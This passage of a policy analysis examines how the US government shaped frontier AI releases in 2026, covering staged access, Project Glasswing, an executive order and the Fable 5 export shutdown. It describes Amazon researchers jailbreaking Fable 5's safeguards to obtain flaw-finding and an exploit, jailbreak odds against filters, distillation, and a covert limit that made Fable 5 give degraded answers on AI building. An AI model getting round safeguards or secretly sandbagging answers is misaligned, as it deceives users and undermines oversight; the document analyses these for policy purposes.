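So far, the suspension has moved some public money and sped up some plans. It has not caused the large loss of customers that R Street and Graylin and Rosenwasser fear, but after only a few months it would be too soon to see one.

### States that want their labs to publish

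Some governments back AI developers to get open models. In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams, including ones led by LG, SK Telecom and Naver, to build national models with public support, and the teams promised open releases. China's State Council called for a stronger open-source ecosystem in its "AI Plus" plan the same month. The US Action Plan also favors open models, which it says have "geostrategic value" because they could become world standards. It offers help with computing power and lets developers choose between open and closed release. Its firmest condition is that researchers with federal funding must disclose the non-sensitive datasets that their AI models use.

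A state whose labs are behind the frontier has good reasons to sell widely and keep little secret. Publishing a model gives rivals little they don't already have, though a state with a leading lab has more to lose by it. Publication also lets every local company adapt the model without paying a foreign supplier.

A state can control its AI labs at home and still let them release models openly to the world, as China does. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The state also holds special stakes in leading AI firms. Yet Chinese labs can still publish weights that foreigners run as they like.

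If a lab depends on selling access to its models, publishing them can be as much of a problem as keeping them secret. GLM-5.2's license lets any company run the model and charge for it without paying Z.ai. The French site Le Recul reports, in *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois*, that Mistral began offering GLM-5.2 on its platform in August. A state that makes openness a condition of support may therefore have to replace some of the lab's income.

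Open weights also support some arguments for wide sale and undermine others. A foreign ministry with its own copy of the weights need not fear a cutoff, but Washington loses the leverage of being able to withdraw access, and the lab can't force a repair on that copy. Paid access preserves both of those powers but leaves the foreign buyer at risk of a cutoff.

### When an ability favors attackers

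The main objection to selling widely is that some AI abilities help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw and can use it the same day, while defenders have to find it, write a fix and get every hospital and water company to install it. The Action Plan notes that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money.

Krikorian replies that openness has consistently favored defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated. That is plausible for Firefox, which has a professional staff and can update its users' browsers automatically, but much less so for old equipment in a small hospital. The 6% repair rate also suggests that defenders' greater numbers don't yet lead to many repairs.

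Holders of this view also argue that attackers can get similar tools elsewhere. Nearly 80 security specialists made this case in an open letter asking the government to lift the June order. As Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, they wrote that Anthropic's models are good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open models are only months behind. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, adds that many Chinese systems have fewer safeguards. Krikorian cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-stage cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models, and the test did not cover the stronger Mythos 5. Krikorian accepts that the models have not been shown to be equal,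 and that a control can delay attackers. A delay of a few months would help a good deal if defenders used it to install fixes.

Graylin and Rosenwasser concede more, accepting that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor a real advantage over fragile financial systems if its safeguards failed. They would keep American models open to the world but regulate them firmly at home, and they cite China's review before launch as proof that a fast-moving industry can withstand such regulation. Krikorian would likewise accept a power to switch models off if the government published a threshold, gave its reasons in writing and let the lab contest them. Under either position, some sales would have to wait if reviewers found a serious danger.

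Another reply is to keep selling the model and restrict a later step in an attack. In biology, where vulnerabilities can't be patched as they can in software, the Action Plan would require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. An attacker with good instructions from a model would still need the material. This approach doesn't carry over to software attacks, which need no such supplier because the model can write the whole weapon.

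## The case for giving the state first access and the market a later or weaker version

A software attack needs no laboratory supplies that a government could screen, so supporters of staged access try to control who gets a model first. The state and a chosen group of defenders use the model to find and repair software flaws before the public gets it or a weaker version. The lab has to delay its public release, but it keeps its product, its owners and most of its customers. The United States moved toward this arrangement in 2026 through a program that Anthropic set up itself, a three-page executive order and a series of private negotiations.

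### What defenders do with a head start

The argument depends on a forecast that other developers will soon have the same ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) made this forecast on April 7, when the company announced it would share its Mythos Preview model with selected defenders. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

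If similar models are coming anyway, withholding Mythos Preview from everyone would leave these flaws unfixed for someone to find with the next model. Selling it openly would give attackers and defenders access at the same time, which favors attackers because repairs take time. Anthropic instead gave access to 11 large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It also offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

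Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. In June, OpenAI set prices of $5 and $30 for the strongest version of its GPT-5.6 model. A lab can therefore charge a lot for a restricted model, although part of the difference may reflect the cost of running it. But about 50 customers are very few for a company that needs billions of dollars.

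Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale. It wanted to develop safeguards that block the most dangerous answers, try them on a less capable model, and then sell models as strong as Mythos with the safeguards in place.

Anthropic and its partners were at first good at finding flaws and much less good at fixing them. In a May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, an internet company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, and specialists, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious. About 91% were real and 62% were as serious as the model had judged, so the large totals are not mainly false alarms.

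But even serious flaws were rarely fixed. Open-source projects had fixed 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Business customers did better with their own code, using one of Anthropic's public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic expected the open-source figure to rise, because maintainers by convention get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Even so, a head start of a few weeks helps a bank with a security department far more than it helps two volunteers who maintain a document reader.

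### The White House objects to 70 more partners

In late April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House opposed the plan, an official confirmed to Bloomberg's Lowenkron and Anderson (*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*).

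Officials' worries about security had some basis. Lowenkron and Anderson report that a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Every additional partner brings more employees and accounts through which the model could leak.

Officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it, and David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its rivals, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government.

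The computing argument is mostly about the limited supply of chips, not secrecy. A hospital that uses Mythos to check its own systems doesn't endanger national security, but it competes with the NSA for chips. Once a state has first access, it may want to keep other defenders waiting so that its own service stays fast. Supporters of staged access seldom count this as a drawback, but it would grow with every agency that came to depend on the model.

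On June 2, Anthropic admitted about 150 new organizations to Project Glasswing, more than twice the number the White House had opposed admitting five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close work with the government and others, but not what changed officials' minds. The new partners were in more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organizations. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought hundreds of thousands of organizations would eventually need such tools.

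By October, the emergency program had become part of Anthropic's regular business. Security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access to the company's strongest models, with fewer blocks on security work. Existing Glasswing members moved to a level called Specialized Access. A lab may therefore continue indefinitely to sell a model's full abilities to approved customers and a restricted version to everyone else.

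### How Executive Order 14409 works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. He had called off a signing in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order reduced the government's time with a model from the 90 days in the May draft to 30, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports.

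The order provides for a classified cyber test, then up to 30 days of voluntary government access, then early access for trusted partners. The text in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies 60 days to create the test and set a threshold. Before designating a model, the NSA's director consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. A lab may ask about a model still in development, and agencies share their assessments "as appropriate".

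Terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk protect the lab while the government has the model. The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no date for general sale and no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider whether to allow up to 30 days for government access in their release schedules. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does. A cautious lab would allow more than 30 days, because the partners also need time.

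The order's clause against mandatory licensing is narrower than it may sound. It keeps officials from citing the section on frontier models as authority for a license requirement, but they can still use powers that Congress gave them elsewhere, which a later clause expressly preserves. The order also creates no rights that a lab could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market.

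An article on the legal site Just Security argues that a real permit system would need either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt without one. This seems right about a formal permit system, but the need for a statute offers less protection against an informal request, because if a lab agrees to wait, a court has nothing to strike down.

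Some supporters of early government access think the order did too little. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praises the test as the foundation for a workable mandatory system, since a regulator first needs a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, prefers a lighter arrangement in which labs would agree to show important new abilities to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few weeks before launch, without any new law. The center already tests models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part voluntarily since 2024.

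### GPT-5.6 waits 13 days

OpenAI was the first American company the government asked to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The company had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and planned to release it to everyone on June 26. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science policy, wanted a small group to get it first.

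About 20 companies got the model that day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, saying it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

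The executive order cannot have been the direct basis for this. Its deadline for creating the framework was still five weeks away, and OpenAI executives told reporters that it did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

The limits covered all three versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI described the middle version, Terra, as about as good as its previous model, GPT-5.5, at half the price, so for many customers the government was delaying a price cut rather than a new ability. Officials may still have wanted to test Terra, because OpenAI reported that all three versions became much better at exploiting flaws when given more time to reason.

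During the limited release, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) indicates that the talks had some effect on the product. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale on July 9. That was 13 days later than planned.

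A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

OpenAI's explanation fits the source's account better. The company wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users. It accepted the limits as "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reasoning makes sense only if OpenAI expected a launch without the government's support to go worse. But OpenAI also said it was releasing the model in phases for safety, because tests cannot capture every way people might use it. Its cooperation is therefore evidence of pressure, but pressure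 may not have been the only motive.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

Early access is valuable even to a company with no interest in security research. A bank can fix its systems before attackers have a similar model, and a software company can build a product on the model before its competitors get access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a place in the trusted partner program as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

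In July it became less clear who gives out these places. On July 14, the White House, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon launched Gold Eagle, a center to coordinate work on software flaws. CNBC, citing one unnamed person, reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which companies could use new AI models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that labs would in future need explicit government approval for their partner lists. It also reports that a White House official called participation voluntary and disputed that the government approves releases at all.

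*GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), from the law firm K&L Gates, describes Gold Eagle much more modestly, as a voluntary center for finding and repairing flaws that is separate from the framework for testing frontier models. The executive order supports this reading. It directs the Treasury to create a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning and distributes repairs, and it covers the choice of trusted partners in a different section. But officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers before any framework existed, so its text is a poor guide to what they will do. CNBC's report could be true even though the order gives Gold Eagle no such task.

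The framework itself might settle the matter if outsiders could read it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration completed it in August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that big companies have read it, while officials largely left developers of open-source models out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked for it to be published.

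Secrecy is especially a problem for those open developers. OpenAI can begin with 20 customers, add more each week and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. A developer that lets anyone download the weights cannot recall the copies, so it has more reason than OpenAI to know the threshold before release, but it is less likely to find out what the threshold is.

In October the framework was still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has seen it and whether it stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would directly affect sales. Anthropic's Glasswing partners are in more than 15 countries, and a lab that needs Washington's consent to serve a foreign ministry cannot promise it a delivery date.

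Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, has tried to get the records through the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), sent in August, point out that Gold Eagle has no new statutory authority and attribute OpenAI's limits to "informal negotiation rather than any public order". An informal agreement may leave few records to request, and agencies can withhold properly classified ones.

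### Reviews by the National Security Agency

The most serious report about the scheme, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), appeared on December 6. VandeHei, who runs the news site Axios, writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. He compares this to a secret regulatory system. He adds that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not specify that the NSA did so.

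VandeHei mentions this in two short paragraphs of an article mainly about encryption, a field in which the administration had asked labs to pause some research. He names no models and gives no dates. "Rejected" could mean that officials opposed a public launch, refused to let partners have a model, or decided that agencies should not use it. These would affect a lab very differently, and only the first would be close to a ban.

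Two days later, the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on cryptography (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*), so its denial leaves much of VandeHei's account unrefuted.

VandeHei calls what he found "smart, proactive thinking". He argues that no federal agency other than the NSA has both the skill and the staff to attack the strongest models in tests and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. This is a reasonable case for involving the NSA but a weaker one for keeping the reviews secret, and VandeHei himself finds it unclear why the administration does so.

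The NSA is also an odd choice as the sole judge of what the public may have. It protects American government systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so the officials' dispute over the browser flaw that Fenwick, the invented lab, found could arise within the agency itself. The executive order requires the director to consult other officials before designating a model, including the head of CISA, whose job is defense, but it leaves the decision to the director.

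Investors would have trouble noticing any of this. When a lab launches a model three months late, they can't tell whether training went badly, the lab found a safety problem, or officials asked it to wait, and the lab may not be free to tell them.

### A secret test and a voluntary request

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has written the fullest criticism of the scheme, but he accepts much of the case for staged access. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he agrees that a president may need to act against a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. He objects that the administration gained this power without a statute and almost entirely in secret.

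A secret threshold makes it hard for a lab to plan a launch. Labs book computing power, hire sales staff and make promises to customers months ahead, and a designation near the end of training can disrupt those plans. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers have little ability to challenge a designation, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define a standard. A lab that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would have to argue against evidence it might not have seen.

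The administration can answer part of this objection. The order lets a lab ask for a decision while it is still developing a model. The administration also has a good reason to keep the test secret, since publishing it could show attackers which methods work and let labs train their models to score just below the threshold. But officials could publish the procedure, including the deadlines, the grounds for choosing partners and the way to appeal, without revealing any test questions.

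The objection that a "voluntary" scheme can become compulsory rests mainly on the order of events in June. On June 2, Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on June 12, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. On June 16, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that the action against Anthropic might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Conner later called the action "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models".

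The White House replies that companies decide for themselves and that any tests or meetings are voluntary. Formally, this is correct. The best evidence that it is also true in practice would be a lab that declined a request, launched on schedule and suffered no consequences. OpenAI chose not to do this, and a smaller company with fewer lawyers would have even less reason to try.

Once officials can influence who gets a model, they can also favor their friends. Conner imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic one use a new model before an election, or that holds back one lab's model while a competitor the president's family has invested in sells its own. He does not claim that either has happened, but he worries that the public would have no way of finding out. He gives more weight to the administration's record, including the Pentagon's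 long legal fight with Anthropic. The James Madison Institute, from the other side of politics, shares the general fear that a later administration will use a control point built for good reasons as a political tool.

The order allows early access only for secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure. An election campaign would struggle to qualify under that wording if anyone could check the list. A bias toward large companies is more likely, because it requires no bad intent. Officials who must choose 20 partners quickly will naturally choose well-known firms with big security departments. Those firms can repair much of the software in wide use, so choosing them may be right, but it also gives them an early look at a tool their smaller competitors want.

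Conner wants Congress to replace the informal scheme with a law that would let a president restrict a model temporarily but require disclosure of the action. The lab could challenge the restriction in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. He regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. In April, Anthropic suggested placing large security projects like Glasswing under an independent body that would bring together companies and the government. Either change would keep the head start while making it harder for officials to extend a delay without explaining it, though a court case could easily take longer than the few months in which a model earns most of its money.

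### What waiting costs the lab

The known delays in 2026 were shorter than critics might expect, and Anthropic imposed the longest one on itself.

| Delay | Who wanted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the announcement of Mythos Preview to the launch of Fable 5, a model of similar strength for general use | Anthropic | About nine weeks |
| From the White House's reported objection to the expansion of Glasswing | White House | About five weeks |
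| From the planned to the actual general launch of GPT-5.6 | White House | 13 days |
| Government access under the executive order | Voluntary | Up to 30 days |
| Partners' access under the executive order | Voluntary | No limit |

The thirteen-day delay was about a tenth as long as GPT-5's time as OpenAI's leading model in 2025. GPT-5 brought in an estimated $6 billion over those roughly four months, or about $650 million every thirteen days. OpenAI probably lost far less than that from the delay, because subscribers kept paying for the older model while they waited. It lost only the additional sales that GPT-5.6 would have attracted during the delay, and perhaps some customers who chose a competitor. The month of previews before June 26 may have cost little, since OpenAI was still testing its safeguards for part of it.

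The table leaves out any model that officials blocked entirely. If VandeHei is right that there were several, nobody outside the labs and the government can measure the scheme's largest drawbacks.

How long the wait should last depends on whom it is meant to protect. If Fenwick asks the NSA for a decision in mid-February and the government uses its full 30 days, the partners get the model in mid-March. Projects took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, so the browser's programmers could finish by the planned launch in April, and Fenwick would lose nothing by waiting.

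The volunteers who maintain the hospitals' software might need the full 90 days that convention allows, and the hospitals would then have to install the fix. If Fenwick waited for both, it could not launch before the middle of June. The government's 30 days and the partners' 90 add up to about four months, which is as long as GPT-5 remained the leading model. Fenwick could afford to give the hospitals that much time only if it had something else to sell from April, such as a version of the new model that is good at ordinary programming and reliably refuses to carry out attacks.

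## Can a capability be sold and withheld at the same time?

In June 2026, Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the kind of product Fenwick would need. Three days later, the US government forced it off the market because it reportedly failed to refuse some requests for help with attacks.

A lab cannot easily remove a skill like hacking from a model. Programmers have to recognize flaws before they can repair them, and the same seems to be true of models, so training that removed a model's ability to hack would probably damage its ability to repair software. Labs therefore tend to leave the skill in the model and control what customers can send to it and receive from it.

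### Filters

The main tool is a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the customer's request and the model's answer and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In early figures that Anthropic gave Fortune (2026), at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5. That figure covers all customers, and the filter might have blocked a security specialist's requests much more often.

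After the relaunch, Anthropic published a description of what the filters should block. Many of the requests are "dual use", meaning attackers and defenders both make them.

| Type of request | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
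| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

A thief and a security tester hired by a hospital may use the same words to request a program that exploits the same flaw, and the classifier cannot tell them apart from the wording alone.

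The boundary for finding flaws also depends on what competitors sell. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021. If someone had tricked a model into finding it then, when no other tool could, the breach would have been serious. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same trick would give an attacker nothing new. A lab can therefore release more of a withheld ability over time without changing the model. But a lab that sets this boundary for itself has a commercial reason to rate its competitors' models highly.

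Anthropic set Fable 5's filter to block many requests that were probably harmless, as what it calls a "safety margin". Suppose Fenwick gets 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous. A filter that catches 99% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 2% of the others would let 10 dangerous ones through and block about 200,000 harmless ones. Fenwick would then have to deal with both officials' worries about the dangerous requests it missed and complaints from customers whose harmless requests it blocked.

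Customers can also get around a filter with unusual prompts, a practice called jailbreaking. A jailbreak can be narrow, unlocking one kind of answer, or universal, unlocking a wide range. Even if a filter stops 99% of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent (1 – 0.99^100).

The lab therefore has to notice people who keep trying to jailbreak its model. In its June 12 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, and that this policy put it at a real disadvantage with customers. A law firm with confidential files might well choose a model whose maker doesn't keep customers' data. Stored data also helps only after the fact, when the lab can close an attacker's account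 but can't take back the answers the model has already given.

Another kind of restriction originally made Fable 5 give degraded answers about how to build powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A hidden limit has an advantage over an open refusal, because people who don't know about it won't try to get around it. But honest customers can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's real ability. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage", and that the company backed down a day after the launch.

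### Checks on the customer

A lab can also sell the full capability only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on the same day as Fable 5. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it.

Vetting fails when an unapproved person uses an approved account or an approved person shares the model's answers. Outsiders who gained access to an earlier Mythos model in April used information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A restricted version has fewer users to monitor than a public one, but each can do more damage.

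Checking nationality is harder than checking that a company is real, because a payment card and an internet address don't reveal citizenship. Nationality matters because export law can treat identical information differently depending on who receives it and where. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a transfer that may need no license if it goes to a Canadian in Canada, but may need one if it goes to a South African living in the United States.

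### Distillation

To distill a model, a rival buys access to it, sends it many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The original lab's classifiers stay on the lab's computers, so the copy runs without them.

At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens of output, a rival could buy a billion tokens of answers to train its own model on for $50,000, plus the price of the questions. Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars. How much of Fable 5's ability the rival would get depends on the tasks it chose and on how good its own model already was.

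Filters give some protection, because the rival can't learn from exploits that Fable 5 never writes. But the rival can still buy answers to ordinary programming questions and train on those. If the ability to attack software comes from general programming skill, as it did in Fenwick's model, the rival may recover some of it from harmless answers. Distillation is also hard to spot when the tasks look like a normal customer's work. Anthropic blocks access to its products from inside China, but a buyer elsewhere could collect the answers and pass them on.

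### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched the two models on Tuesday, June 9. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Researchers at Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, then got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to the White House.

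Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before exporting either model anywhere or giving any foreign national access, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Freifeld and Shepardson, whose agency saw a copy, report that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries could use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

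Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed on sale. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the order also locked out some of the people who might have repaired the safeguards.

### What Sacks and Anthropic say happened

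David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, gave the government's side on X the next day. Rozenshtein and Tom's Hardware both report his account, which differs from Anthropic's on almost every important point.

| | Sacks's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The bypass | It broke the barrier between the consumer product and the full cyber abilities of Mythos | It was narrow, and amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws |
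| The danger | It enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It exposed minor, known flaws that other public models could also find |
| Before the order | Officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused | The government gave only verbal evidence, and the letter gave no details of its concern |
| The reason for the order | A reluctant last resort, unrelated to earlier disputes | A misunderstanding, based on a standard that would stop every lab from releasing new models |

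Both sides agree that a bypass existed, but Anthropic has published more evidence about how dangerous it was. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that all eight other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, reproduced Amazon's one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta, read Amazon's findings and described the prompts as support for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

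Neither source is fully independent. Anthropic ran its own tests, and Moussouris appears to be the outside specialist it brought in to assess the report. The tests also cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained, so they can't rule out that a more skilled attacker could have used the same method to get something worse. Officials may have feared this.

Whether Amodei refused to act is unverified. According to the Atlantic Council, a White House official anonymously told Politico that the order came "after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's statement on the night of the shutdown did not mention a request to withdraw the model. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company that considered the bypass trivial might well have declined to withdraw its main product over it. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether officials had sought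 a voluntary pause and how much time they had allowed (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Officials also gave inconsistent reasons for the order. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that another official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, which raised the prospect of distillation. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak. The suspicion remains unconfirmed, but it matters because a better filter on Fable 5 would do nothing about a group that had already accessed Mythos.

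Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

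### The return and its conditions

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington on Monday, June 15. Its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, and officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns (Fortune, 2026).

Mythos 5 came back first. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic supply it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) shows from the letter that the permission also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic.

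The version with fewer safeguards returned while the heavily filtered one stayed off the market, which makes sense if officials trusted a list of known customers more than any filter. The list also removed the need to sort those customers' employees by nationality.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. Within days, some users complained about tighter limits on programming and refusals of basic biology questions. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

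Anthropic accepted several conditions, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- The government would get earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- Anthropic would report serious jailbreaks and malicious activity.
- It would provide staff and computing power for government testing and joint research.
- It would work with officials on security protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models.

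Anthropic presented much of this as voluntary cooperation. But Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman wrote that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The government can therefore enforce those commitments by threatening another shutdown. Anthropic still had to negotiate access to Mythos 5 for its other Glasswing partners.

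Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds no ability would get the lowest rating whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass would probably get that rating. A shared scale could stop officials from treating every bypass as an emergency, though they may hesitate to adopt one written by the companies it would protect.

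### Weights, answers and remote use

Lutnick most likely used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule. The department had often used these letters to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

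The four House members understood that Lutnick had relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users and partly on a power over emerging technologies. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for using that power. Kessler told the committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not require one. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the question open.

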